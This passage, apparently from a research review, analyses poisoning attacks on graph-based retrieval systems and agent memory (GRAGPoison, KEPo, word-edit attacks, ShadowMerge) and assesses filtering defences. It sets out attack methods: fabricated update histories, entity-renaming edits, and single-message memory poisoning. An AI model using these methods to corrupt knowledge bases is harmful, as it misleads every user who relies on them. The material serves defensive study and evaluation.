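These are untargeted success rates, so they include any mistakes GraphRAG would have made without an attack. The paper also reports 100% "clean accuracy", but that measures whether answers changed on questions the attacker did not target. It does not show how many target questions GraphRAG answered correctly before the attack.

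The share of replies that contain the false relation is better evidence that the attack caused the errors. This share is close to the success rate on all four sets. It is slightly higher on three of them, so some replies there repeated the false relation and still reached the right answer.

In a targeted version, the attacker replaces a supporting entity with the wrong answer they want, so that the false path leads to it. The attack succeeded on 89.2% of the MuSiQue questions, 74.5% of the geographic ones, 73.8% of the medical ones and 95.0% of the cybersecurity ones. The targeted comparison with PoisonedRAG is doubtful because PoisonedRAG's targeted and untargeted rates are identical on all four sets, which could happen only if every wrong answer was the one the attacker chose.

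The claimed reduction in poison text also needs correcting. The abstract says GRAGPoison uses "less than 68%" of the poison text, while the introduction says it uses 68% less. In the table above, GRAGPoison used 68% as much text as PoisonedRAG on the geographic questions, a reduction of 32%. The reductions on the other three sets were 16% to 19%. They were larger when a smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B, wrote the poison for both attacks, but did not exceed 58%. The targeted version of GRAGPoison used more text than PoisonedRAG on two of the four sets.

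Any saving depends on the target questions sharing relations. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and used MuSiQue's labels for shared relations when they built their questions. An attacker targeting unrelated questions would have to poison a separate relation for nearly every one.

The attack still succeeded on most questions when other conditions changed. Against LightRAG, it succeeded on 77% to 95% of questions. On MuSiQue, success fell only from 92.5% to 89.2% as the corpus grew from a quarter of its full size to its full size. With Llama 3.1-8B as the writer, success fell to 58.7% on the geographic questions but stayed at 96.9% on the cybersecurity ones. The smaller model's main weakness was identifying which relations a question involved.

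*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a much smaller effect in an independent test. The test targeted a LightRAG system built on British building regulations, and its hypotheses and success criteria were registered before the attack. An attack modelled on GRAGPoison succeeded on 22 of 150 questions (15%). An answer counted as a success only if it left out the correct value, included the attacker's value and was not a refusal. This stricter rule and the different corpus probably explain part of the gap. The paper also found that the poison reached the model through entity and relation descriptions, which in that system carried no record of their source documents.

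GRAGPoison leaves a structural trace. An entity gains several new neighbours at once, each also linked to the subject of the false relation, and all the links come from a few recent texts. The competing edge alone is weaker evidence, since a piece of malware can use more than one technique.

### A false fact as the latest development

GRAGPoison adds a date and a reason to make one false relation believable, and *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole attack around that idea. The attacker first asks the system the target question and notes the current answer. A language model then writes a short history that starts with an invented background, moves on to the true fact, describes growing doubts about it and ends with the false fact as current knowledge, backed by an authoritative-sounding source. In the paper's medical example, the history presents the standard tests for a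 cancer as the old practice and a different set of tests as the new one.

The true fact's entities are probably already in the graph, so the extracted relations, including the false one, join an existing community instead of forming a small separate cluster. The order of events also makes the model more likely to treat the false fact as an update.

Chen and colleagues explain the design with conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has already read a text X:

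C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

where p(Y | X) is the probability the model gives to Y after X, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. A bare false claim is surprising after the true fact. If the text describes a gradual change first, each step is easier to predict, and the false fact becomes the natural ending. They conclude that the whole story has a lower perplexity than the bare claim and so fits into the graph more easily.

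This argument is weaker than it looks. It assumes that the false fact becomes almost certain once the model has read the story. Part of the reduction in perplexity also comes from averaging over a text about twice as long. The attacked retrieval systems rank entities and communities by similarity and connections, not by perplexity.

Their experiments are better evidence for the design. On questions about stories, the full attack succeeded 63.3% of the time against LightRAG's local retrieval. Its success rate fell to 45.4% without the invented background, 46.5% without the transition from the true fact to the false one, and 36.6% without either.

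The main experiment used three question sets: one on little-known fiction, one on cancer guidelines, and MuSiQue. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o judged that the reply supported the attacker's answer and didn't contradict it elsewhere. The table gives success rates averaged over the three sets. HippoRAG 2 is a graph-based system designed to work like long-term memory.

| System and retrieval | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
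|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, local | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

KEPo's lead comes mostly from the fiction and medical questions. On MuSiQue, with GraphRAG's local retrieval, KEPo succeeded on 83.2% of questions and GRAGPoison on 80.2%, while on the medical questions the rates were 63.2% and 28.7%. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of GRAGPoison and gave it one poisoned text per question. This may have weakened the attack, since the original spreads several texts across the corpus.

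Global retrieval was harder to poison, probably because a short text has little influence on the summary of a whole community. The GraphRAG figures come from nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version that picks the highest-ranked communities instead of drafting an answer from every batch of summaries. The figures therefore don't fully test the global retrieval that Edge and colleagues designed.

With LightRAG's local retrieval on the medical questions, the poison ranked first for only 5% of questions and in the top ten for 69%, yet the attack succeeded on 57%. The model must often have based its answers on the false story even when true material ranked above it.

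When an attacker targets many related questions, KEPo can also link the separate stories. It pairs stories that have similar false answers and invents relations between their best-connected entities, which merges small poisoned communities into a larger one. Linking raised the average success rate by less than two percentage points on every system. Linking more than about five stories helped little further, and the success rate dropped slightly at eight.

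The attack leaves a sequence of events around a true fact in the graph, with one document supplying both the background and everything that supposedly replaced it. The linked version also adds connections between topics that no other document connects. A genuine news report or a revised medical guideline could produce a similar sequence of events, so the sequence alone doesn't prove an attack.

### Changing a few words in existing documents

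A defender who watches only for new documents would miss an attacker who edits existing ones. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests two such attacks. One targets the answer to a particular question, and the other tries to damage the whole graph.

The targeted attack looks for the place where a small edit will have the most influence. It takes an entity from the question and scores each community that contains the entity:

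V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

Here D is the number of connections the entity has within the community, C is its betweenness centrality (how often it lies on the shortest routes between other entities) and L is the length of the community's summary. A high score means the entity is important and the attacker has little text to outweigh. The attack then traces only the entity and its immediate neighbours back to the source passages, and has a language model alter facts or tone in the most influential ones. When the operator rebuilds the graph, the altered claims enter the community summaries.

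Wen and colleagues tested this on *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia articles about financial crises. The attack succeeded on 93.1%, 89.5% and 91.2% of target questions, compared with about 70% for PoisonedRAG. The success rate rose from 55.8% with one edited passage per question to 81.3% with two and 91.2% with three. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so one answer changes a result by three to five percentage points.

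The paper's introduction understates how much text the attack typically changes, because it pairs the best success rate with the smallest edit, which was 48 words in *The Little Prince*. The average edit was 155 words for that book, and 325 and 334 words for the two Wikipedia articles, or about 0.8% of their text. The paper also gives the length of *The Little Prince* as 94,496 words, which seems far too high for a short children's book and may be a count of characters. If so, the attack changed a larger share of the book than the paper reports.

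The attacker in this test also needs more knowledge than the paper's threat model allows. Wen and colleagues write that the attacker has no access to the graph, but the scoring formula uses the graph's communities and connections. Someone attacking a single public article could build a similar graph. That would be much harder for a company's mixed collection of documents, most of which the attacker has never seen.

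Their second attack makes references to an entity vaguer or changes the form of its name, and doesn't need a false claim. A text might call the same place "Manchester", "the town" and "it", and the extraction model has to work out that these mean one entity. If it fails, facts that belong to one node end up on several nodes or disappear, which breaks the paths connecting those facts. Edge and colleagues merged entities only when their names matched exactly, so changed names should do the most damage across chunks, while vague pronouns mainly affect extraction within a chunk.

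The attack lowered accuracy from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. An ordinary attack that swaps words for synonyms lowered it only to 85% on both. These figures would all fit a test of 20 questions, in which case the first attack made each system answer nine fewer questions correctly. It changed 32 words in *The Little Prince* and 60 in a Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War.

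The damage to the graph itself is harder to interpret. For the article on the war, GraphRAG extracted 379 relations from the clean text and 390 from the altered text, but only 28% of the original relations remained, a loss of about 274 after a change of 60 words. Some of the difference may be normal variation, since language models don't extract exactly the same graph every time and the paper includes no comparison with a graph rebuilt from the unchanged text.

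An operator who keeps earlier versions of the documents can find either attack by comparing versions. In the graph, the targeted attack leaves a changed relation or description around a well-connected entity. The attack on references leaves near-duplicate entities and broken paths, but possibly no false fact, so a check for false triples alone could miss it.

### Writing to a graph through ordinary conversation

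Some AI agents keep their long-term memory as a graph. After a conversation, a language model extracts entities and relations from what the user wrote and merges them into the graph. If several people share the agent, one person's message can become evidence in the agent's answer to another. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) attacks this kind of memory with a single ordinary message. The attacker has a normal user account, cannot see the graph and has to guess which entity a later question will involve.

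The false relation has the same entity and the same type of relation as a true one, but a different value:

- true: (a, r⁺, v⁺)
- false: (a, r⁻, v⁻), where the memory treats r⁻ as equivalent to r⁺, and v⁻ conflicts with v⁺

In the film example, these could be (Manchester, located in, Massachusetts) and (Manchester, situated in, England). The memory system treats "located in" and "situated in" as equivalent and stores both relations around the same entity without determining which value is right. A later question about Manchester retrieves both, and the model has to choose between them.

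ShadowMerge prepares its message in three stages. It picks an entity that related questions are likely to retrieve, chooses a conflicting relation that the memory will probably match with the true one, and searches for natural wording from which the extraction model will recover that relation. Since the attacker has no access to the real system, all three stages rely on public data and stand-in models. In a smaller test, replacing any one stage with a simpler method lowered the attack's success rate from 91% to between 54% and 57%.

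The main experiment used Mem0, an open-source memory system, with GPT-5.5 both extracting the graph and answering questions. The agents worked on medical questions, shopping, and office tasks that involve tools. The experiment included 113 separate attacks, each with five related questions. An attack succeeded when the agent gave the attacker's answer. This happened for 94.5% of medical questions, 90.0% of shopping questions and 97.0% of tool tasks, an average of 93.8%. The agents did 97.3% of unrelated tasks correctly after the attack, compared with 98.4% before it.

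Luo and colleagues also recorded how far the false relations got.

| Stage | ShadowMerge, share of cases |
|---|---|
| The memory extracted the false relation | 95.8% |
| It attached the relation to the intended entity | 95.8% |
| A later question retrieved it | 94.8% |
| The agent gave the attacker's answer | 93.8% |

About two thirds of the losses happened at extraction. Once a question had retrieved the false relation, GPT-5.5 nearly always adopted it. An adapted version of GRAGPoison reached the retrieval stage in 57.9% of cases and succeeded in 43.5%. It had to use the same ordinary messages instead of adding documents to a corpus, so this did not test GRAGPoison as Liang and colleagues designed it. ShadowMerge put the false relation at the top of the results in 91.6% of retrievals, compared with 26.2% for the adapted GRAGPoison.

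The memories in this experiment were very small. Each began with 20 unrelated interactions, followed by one honest message about the entity and then the poisoned message, so there was little true evidence against the false relation. The success rate was still 90% with 40 unrelated interactions, but unrelated interactions don't contradict the poison. The experiment didn't test a memory in which many users had confirmed the true value, which might be much harder to corrupt.

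Changing the models had only a modest effect on attack success. In tests on 30 of the attacks, the success rate was 95% to 97% when DeepSeek-V4 Pro or Gemini-3.1 Pro answered the questions, and 86% to 96% when they extracted the graph. When a model rephrased the poisoned message before storage, average success stayed at 91%, because the new wording usually kept the same entity, relation and value. On Graphiti, a second memory system, the success rate was 80%, but this test used only ten of the tool attacks.

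ShadowMerge leaves a pair of different values, supplied by two users, for the same relation of the same entity. A program can find such pairs easily when a relation allows only one value, such as a person's date of birth. But many relations allow several values, and two honest users may also disagree or report the same fact at different times.

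## Whether graphs are harder or easier to poison than documents

Showing that a graph is easier to poison than a store of passages requires attacking both kinds of system with the same questions, so the high success rates of attacks written for graphs aren't enough to show it.

A graph might be harder to poison than documents, because a false sentence has to become an edge in the graph, survive merging with what other documents say and outrank the true edges. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) modifies GraphRAG on the assumption that structured knowledge reduces the harm from inaccurate retrieved text. But a graph might also make a successful attack more damaging, because several questions can depend on one edge and a single false relation can spoil all of their answers. Liang and colleagues argue that graphs have both effects and call this a security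 paradox.

### The same attack on plain RAG and on graphs

Liang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against a plain passage system and two graph systems, with the four question sets they later used to test GRAGPoison.

| Question set | Plain RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geographic | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medical | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

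The attack's success rate was 29 to 34 percentage points lower on the graph systems for the MuSiQue and cybersecurity question sets, and 10 to 13 points lower for the other two. It still succeeded on more than half of the questions in every case.

Poisoning may not explain the whole gap, because these untargeted rates include mistakes made without an attack. Plain RAG may make more of those mistakes, since most of the questions require joining two facts, which GraphRAG, unlike plain RAG, was designed to do.

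Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a separate rate for questions the system answered correctly before the attack. On that measure, PoisonedRAG averaged 78.3% against plain RAG, 31.5% against GraphRAG's local retrieval, 30.7% against LightRAG's and 42.6% against HippoRAG 2. Global retrieval lowered the rate further, to 8.3% for GraphRAG and 22.9% for LightRAG. This is stronger evidence of protection than Liang and colleagues' results, and the gaps are larger.

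However, Zou and colleagues designed PoisonedRAG for passage stores, so it should do worse elsewhere. A real attacker would choose an attack that suits the system. In tests by Liang and colleagues, GraphRAG's protection disappeared against GRAGPoison, which did about as well against GraphRAG as PoisonedRAG did against plain RAG (89.2% and 88.4% on MuSiQue, and 96.4% and 97.4% on cybersecurity). On the geographic and medical questions, GRAGPoison did 5 to 6 points better.

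In tests by Chen and colleagues, graph retrieval still gave some protection. Their own attack, KEPo, succeeded on 79.8% of questions against plain RAG, 72.2% against GraphRAG's local retrieval and 65.3% against LightRAG's. GRAGPoison's success rate fell further, from 79.5% on plain RAG to 53.8% on GraphRAG's local retrieval. Both attacks were designed for graphs but succeeded more often, on average, against plain RAG. On MuSiQue, the difference for KEPo was only two percentage points.

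Local retrieval from GraphRAG or LightRAG lowered the success rate of a well-chosen attack by 0 to about 15 points. Global retrieval lowered it much more, but it is designed for broad questions about a whole collection, so an operator can't simply switch to it for questions about single facts.

### Why ordinary poison does worse on a graph

Liang and colleagues propose three causes, and Chen and colleagues give a similar account.

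Building a graph can weaken a poisoned text because the extraction model keeps entities and relations and drops much of the rest, which may include the important part of the false text. PoisonedRAG includes a copy of the target question in its text so that a passage store will retrieve it, but the extraction model paraphrases or cuts that copy. The copy would help less anyway, since GraphRAG compares the user's question with entity descriptions rather than with the original passages. Chen and colleagues apply the same argument to prompt injection, saying that an order to ignore earlier instructions names no meaningful entities, so nothing from it enters the graph. However, GraphRAG and LightRAG also give the answering model pieces of source text, so the order could still reach it that way.

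Clean text can also correct poisoned text. According to Liang and colleagues, when the model that writes the descriptions sees a true and a false statement together, it tends to write the accurate one. They attribute this to a preference for coherent over conflicting information, but don't report how often it happens. It can only help when the true statement is in the corpus and the model sees it alongside the false one.

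The last is ranking by degree, the number of connections an entity has. In their Stuxnet example, PoisonedRAG adds the claim that user training can stop the malware. "User Training" becomes a new entity with few connections, while "DLL Injection", which lies on the true path, probably has many. GraphRAG prioritizes relations attached to well-connected entities, so the true path is more likely to reach the model.

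The explanation based on ranking has the best experimental support. Adding supporting relations, which give a false entity more connections, sharply raised GRAGPoison's success, as this explanation predicts. However, neither paper counts how many of PoisonedRAG's false statements were lost at extraction, merging or ranking.

The master's thesis by He, which tested LightRAG on building regulations, gives some evidence against the other two causes. Passages written in PoisonedRAG's style added 7,186 relations that came only from injected text, so extraction did not keep the poison out of the graph. For two questions, the thesis also recorded everything the model received, three times each. The false claim was in the entity or relation descriptions all six times, so merging with clean text had not corrected it. But the attack had already succeeded on those two questions, so they don't show how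 often a false claim survives merging.

These protections don't apply when an attacker can edit an existing graph directly, because the false triple skips the extraction step that might lose it and the merging step that might correct it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, KG-RAG systems sometimes left retrieved false triples out of their answers, but that resistance came from the language model, which passage-based systems also use.

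### How many questions one insertion can reach

The main reason to think that graphs are easier to poison is that several questions can depend on the same relation, so one false relation can affect all of them. In GRAGPoison, each false relation was used to attack 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. But each one needs at least eight short texts by default, because the attack includes three versions of the relation and more text for each of five supporting entities. That is less than half a question per text, compared with a fifth for PoisonedRAG, which uses five texts per question. GRAGPoison is more efficient, but by less than the number of questions per relation suggests.

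*Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) reports 3.41 to 6.00 questions affected per change to the graph index, compared with 0.32 to 1.36 for PoisonedRAG. On one set of multi-step questions, 49 changes among HippoRAG 2's 311,419 index structures were enough for a 94% success rate. These figures count altered index structures, not inserted documents, so they don't show how much an outsider would have to write.

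Passage stores have the same weakness. *UniC-RAG* (2025) describes an attack that optimises a small number of texts to target many unrelated questions at once. With 100 texts in a store of millions, it succeeded on over 90% of about 2,000 questions, or roughly 18 successes per text. Its aims include sending users to a malicious website or making the system refuse to answer. One text can do this for many questions because the harmful output doesn't depend on the question. A false relation in a graph can instead give each question its own plausible wrong answer. Because the two attacks have different effects and ran on different systems, their results don't show which kind of store lets an attacker reach more questions.

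Graph construction can also go wrong without any false claim, as it did in Wen and colleagues' attack on names and pronouns. Plain RAG doesn't have this weakness because it has no extraction step to disrupt. Wen and colleagues conclude that operators should treat graph construction as a core part of security rather than as routine preparation.

### A registered test on building regulations

The thesis by He, dated November 2026, kept the system fixed and compared two ways of writing the poison. The author registered ten hypotheses, with their tests and thresholds, on 4 October 2026, before the first attack. Registration makes it harder to choose a favourable test after seeing the results. One hypothesis was that poison aimed at the graph would succeed more often than poison aimed at text retrieval. The author added this comparison to the main set of tests in a dated amendment, after designing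 the graph attack but before running it.

The experiment tested LightRAG on an official manual and the UK government's Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting the building regulations. LightRAG extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations from 850 chunks. DeepSeek V4 Flash built the clean graph, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered the 150 questions, 120 of which asked for numbers, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

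Both attacks used five passages per question. In the text attack, each passage opened with the question and continued with a false version of the provision. The graph attack followed GRAGPoison's steps. It made a false claim about when a provision applies and attached the claim to an entity, such as hot water, that appears in more than one part of the regulations.

The thesis author left the question and any claim to be more recent out of the graph attack so that the comparison would isolate the layer each attack targeted. But Liang and colleagues had found that the false date was the most useful part of GRAGPoison's wording, so the author tested a weaker version of the attack.

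Each question was run three times, and an attack counted as successful on a question if it succeeded in at least two runs. Under the thesis's strict scoring rule, an attack failed if the answer gave any of the required values.

The text attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions (22%) and the graph attack on 22 (15%), the opposite of the registered prediction. The author could not build a graph poison for seven questions, which count as failures of the graph attack. Without those seven, the text attack succeeded on 31 of 143 questions and the graph attack on 22.

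The statistical test uses only the questions on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. The text attack alone succeeded on 20 questions, and the graph attack alone on 9. If the two attacks were equally effective, a split at least this favourable to text would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.031). But the thesis had seven main tests and used Holm's correction, which lowers the significance threshold to reduce the risk of a false positive. The first threshold was 0.05/7, or about 0.0071, which the p-value did not meet. The result therefore doesn't support the prediction that graph poison would do better, or establish that text poison is stronger.

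Both attacks removed the right value from answers far more often than they planted the false one. The required values were missing from 60% and 62% of answers in the two halves of the text test, and from 52% and 50% in the graph test. Without an attack, about 90% of the system's answers were fully correct.

"Text" and "graph" here describe how the poison was written, not where it was stored. LightRAG retrieved source chunks as well as entities and relations. The text poison added more relations to the graph than the graph poison did (7,186 against 6,416), and 428 of the 429 answers under the graph attack cited an injected passage. The results therefore do not compare a graph with a plain passage store.

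A later run switched off graph retrieval. On 75 questions targeted by the text attack, the share of fully correct answers fell from 92% to 71%, so text poison works without the graph. With graph retrieval on, the same poisoned index had produced answers without the right value 60% of the time. Taken at face value, this means the graph made the poison more harmful, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues found. But the later run asked each question only once, and the thesis draws no conclusion about the graph's effect.

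The thesis also provides little evidence about shared relations, because each question had its own five passages. Among the 60 questions whose poisoned entity was shared with another target, the text attack succeeded on 11 and the graph attack on 9. Among the other 83, the text attack succeeded on 20 and the graph attack on 13. The gap between the attacks was smaller where entities were shared, but there were too few successes to tell whether sharing helped.

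This thesis tests one system, with one model writing the answers and its author writing the questions. The comparison is more credible than most because its design was registered, but it can't settle whether graphs in general are harder to poison than documents.

### Why the success rates differ so much

GRAGPoison succeeded on 89% of MuSiQue questions in tests by Liang and colleagues, while the two attacks in the thesis succeeded on 15% and 22%. These figures are not comparable, so the difference doesn't measure how well either system resists poisoning.

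The difference in success rates is partly due to scoring. The 89% counts every wrong answer as a success, so the closest figure for the graph attack in the thesis is the 50% to 52% of answers that lacked the right value. But the targeted version of GRAGPoison also reached 89%, even though it had to produce the attacker's answer, so scoring can't explain the whole difference.

A strict scoring rule can also miss real harm. In a small separate test, He inserted fake notices that changed three provisions. All 18 answers repeated the false value as the current rule, but none counted as a successful attack because each also mentioned the true value.

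The questions also differed. A MuSiQue question needs at least two relations, and a false version of any one can lead to a wrong answer. Most of the building questions ask for values stated in one paragraph or table, which LightRAG can retrieve alongside the poison. With one poisoned passage per question, every answer under the text attack cited that passage, but the attack succeeded only 16% and 11% of the time in the two halves of the test. The model was also receiving the correct text. With five poisoned passages per question, the average answer cited about seven clean sources as well.

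The two studies also used different corpora and models. One used general knowledge and GPT-4o-mini, and the other used official regulations and a newer DeepSeek model. Neither varied these factors in a way that would show how much each contributed.

Comparing attacks within each study is safer, but even then the results conflict. Liang and colleagues found that GRAGPoison beat PoisonedRAG against LightRAG on MuSiQue, 89.3% to 59.6%. GRAGPoison also did better in Chen and colleagues' tests. In the thesis, the graph attack did worse, probably because it lacked the claim of recency, but the thesis did not test the same attack with that claim restored.

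### How the two kinds of poisoning differ

Success rates also don't measure how easily an operator can find and remove the poison. In a passage store, a reader can see the false sentence in full, and the question that PoisonedRAG copies into the passage makes the text look odd. A false triple has no surrounding text to judge, and an extracted description may mix a false claim with true ones in text the model generated. Graph poison should therefore be harder for a person to notice, but this inference rests on the design of the systems, not on a test with human readers.

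Removing poison is also likely to take more work when the graph is built from documents. Liang and colleagues note that GraphRAG must rebuild its whole index when the corpus changes. LightRAG can add documents without a full rebuild, but its poisoned descriptions would still need correcting.

| Difference | Passage store | Existing graph | Graph extracted from documents | Status of the evidence |
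|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit altered | A passage | A triple | A document, and through it entities, relations and descriptions | Measured |
| Route to retrieval | Similarity to the question | Triples or paths near the question's entity | Similarity to descriptions, with priority for well-connected entities in GraphRAG | Measured, though the effect of connections was tested mainly on GraphRAG |
| Questions reached per insertion | A fifth of a question per text in PoisonedRAG; about 20 in UniC-RAG | Not tested, since the attacks chose triples for each question | Less than half a question per text in GRAGPoison | Measured in separate studies for passages and extracted graphs; unknown for existing graphs |
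| Visibility to a reader | The false sentence appears in full | A bare claim with no surrounding text | The claim may be mixed into a longer description | Argued |
| Traceability | To one document, if the system records it | Depends on whether the graph records sources | Descriptions had no record of their sources in one LightRAG system | Measured on that system; otherwise argued |
| Ease of removal | Delete the passage | Delete the triple | Delete the document and rebuild what drew on it | Argued; the cost is unknown |

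## What document-level filtering catches and what it misses

Document-level filtering accepts or rejects documents or passages one at a time, based on their content or source. An operator can usually add such a filter without changing the retriever or the model, and in tests several filters have brought attack success close to the ordinary error rate. Each filter depends on an assumption about how poison looks, how it behaves or where it comes from. An attacker who knows the filter can write text to evade it. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) criticises a broader assumption behind filters that act after retrieval, that a system can find and remove the poison before the model uses it.

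### Unusual wording

The simplest content filter measures perplexity, on the assumption that poisoned text reads unnaturally and so a language model assigns it low probability. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the perplexity of clean and poisoned texts and found that some poisoned texts stood out, but many fell within the range of clean ones. This overlap is unsurprising because attackers usually have a language model write the false claim.

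FilterRAG, the defence that Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looks for a more specific trace. A PoisonedRAG text has to match the question and push an answer, so it packs words from both into a short space. For each retrieved passage d, a small language model reads the question q and that passage alone and gives a provisional answer a. The filter then computes

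density = Σ freq(w, d) / unique(d)

where the sum runs over the words w in d that match, or nearly match, a word in q or a. Here freq(w, d) is the number of times w occurs in d, and unique(d) is the number of different words in d. The filter discards any passage with a density of 0.2 or more.

With GPT-4o generating the answers, FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 86% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 93% to 9% on HotpotQA. A clean system gave the attacker's answer 2% and 9% of the time, so the filter removed almost all of the attack's effect. Accuracy with the filter was 77% and 82%, compared with 83% and 91% for the clean system, because the filter also discarded some good passages.

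The filter's results depend on its threshold. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, a threshold of 0.1 lowered attack success to 5% but also lowered accuracy to 62%. At 0.2 the figures were 9% and 84%, and at 0.5 they were 54% and 28%. The test also favoured the filter, because every set of four retrieved texts contained two clean ones, and the model needed only two. PoisonedRAG normally fills nearly all the retrieved places with poisoned texts. Edemacu and colleagues tested no other attack, and an attack that doesn't copy the question, such as GRAGPoison, should have a lower density.

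### Similar passages and majority votes

Other filters compare passages with each other. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) describes a common step in which the operator computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of every text and removes exact duplicates before indexing. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this step stops only an attacker who inserts identical copies.

Clustering can catch looser similarity. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) explains that poisoned texts written for the same question tend to share phrasing or a template, so their embeddings lie close together. TrustRAG, a defence by Zhou and colleagues, splits the retrieved texts into two clusters and looks for a suspiciously tight one. It also measures word overlap to avoid discarding clean texts that share a cluster with poisoned ones. In a second stage, the language model writes out relevant information from its training, compares this with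 the remaining texts and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

RobustRAG assumes that most of the retrieved evidence is clean. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how the model answers from each retrieved text separately, the system discards keywords that appear in few of the answers, and the model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords. A single false text can therefore affect only one of the initial answers.

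Zhou and colleagues tested both defences against PoisonedRAG, with Llama 3.1-8B as the model. The table gives attack success on Natural Questions. A poison rate of 20% means one poisoned document.

| Defence | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 46% | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 50% | 2% | 3% | 19% | 6% |
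| TrustRAG, both stages | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Clustering worked well against several similar poisoned texts but poorly against a single one, which has nothing to cluster with. Voting worked better against one poisoned text than against several, and got steadily worse as poisoned texts approached a majority. Even a single poisoned text succeeded against RobustRAG, a voting defense, on 27% of questions. One reason may be that few clean texts supply an answer to count, since Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the true answer.

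Voting also lowered accuracy and slowed the system. With GPT-4o and no attack, RobustRAG's accuracy was 45% to 56% on the three question sets, compared with 76% to 82% for a system without it. RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long as ordinary retrieval with the Llama model, while TrustRAG took about twice as long.

TrustRAG's protection against a single poisoned document came almost entirely from the second stage. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, clustering alone lowered the success rate of one PoisonedRAG text from 39% to 35%, while both stages together lowered it to 4%. The second stage relies on what the model learned in training, which suits these question sets because they cover general knowledge. It would help much less with questions about a company's private records or anything that happened after training.

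### Passages that change the answer

A poisoned passage has to influence the answer in order to do harm, however normal it looks. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, use this as the basis of a filter. (A different defence, in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), has the same name.) The system answers once with all k retrieved passages and then once more without each passage in turn. It scores passage i as

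Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ · max(0, ΔHᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i, ΔHᵢ is the fall in the model's uncertainty when passage i is absent, and λ is 0.5. The system removes the passage with the highest score and answers again. With five passages, the scoring takes six runs of the model instead of one.

Kumar and colleagues report that this filter reduced attack success to zero in every completed test on Natural Questions, with 5% to 30% of the samples poisoned. Their other layer, a retriever trained to rank false passages lower, left attack success at 7.2% when used alone at a poison rate of 10%. But the attack was weak, since even an undefended keyword retriever kept its success rate between 0% and 1.1%. The researchers created the poison by having a model falsify correct passages. They did not test against PoisonedRAG, and they call doing so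 the most important next step.

The formula also has a weakness when several poisoned passages make the same claim. Suppose four of the five passages falsely claim that Manchester is in England and one correctly gives Massachusetts. Removing any one false passage has no effect, because the other three still support the same answer. Removing the true passage may make the model more certain, so the filter could give it the highest score and delete it. Even with only one false passage, the first term of the score is large for any passage that changes the answer, whether true or false, so only the second term favours removing the poison.

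### Attacks that need only one document

An attacker who inserts only one document avoids detection by clustering. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe AuthChain, an attack that aims to get a single document retrieved and trusted even when the question requires several linked facts and the model's own knowledge contradicts the document. They report that it succeeded more often than earlier attacks across six models and was better at evading existing defences. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that CorruptRAG, which also uses single documents, works against newer models.

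When only one retrieved passage is false, the RAGuard filter works better than clustering, because removing that passage should change the answer. A vote also helps if enough of the other passages contain the correct answer. Neither the filter nor the vote is reliable against an attacker who adapts. *Cordon-MAS* describes Confundo, a 2026 attack that trains a model to write poisoned text that still works after the system splits, reranks or paraphrases it. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, in which a reranker suppressed injected text until the attacker edited about 1% of the text's characters, which restored most of the attack's success.

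### The same filters on a graph

An attacker who edits an existing graph may leave no document to inspect. The triple (Manchester, located in, England) has no writing style, and if a program turned it into a sentence, the result would be as fluent as the true version. With only three short terms, there is also little for the density filter to measure. Vandalism detectors for Wikidata examine the nearest equivalent to a document, which is the edit that added the triple, with its author and time.

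Voting and leave-one-out tests could still work on triples, but they would have to compare whole paths, because no single triple answers the film question. In the Bachelet example, nearly all the retrieved paths led to false answers, so a vote would include very little true evidence.

Documents can pass every filter and still do harm once the system joins them in a graph. For example, an accurate encyclopedia article about Manchester, England, would pass, but merging entities by exact name could still add an edge from the film's Manchester to England. The article's text could let a model distinguish the two cities, but the edge lacks that context. An attacker could exploit this with true documents, and checking each one for false statements would not catch it. Removing the article's text at question time would not remove the edge either.

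### One document with several votes

Merging also breaks the independence that voting needs. Suppose five documents mention the Manchester in the film. Documents 1 to 4 place it in Massachusetts, and document 5, which an attacker wrote, places it in England and presents this as a correction. In a passage store, the model answers from each document separately and the vote is four to one for Massachusetts. The attacker would need more poisoned documents to win.

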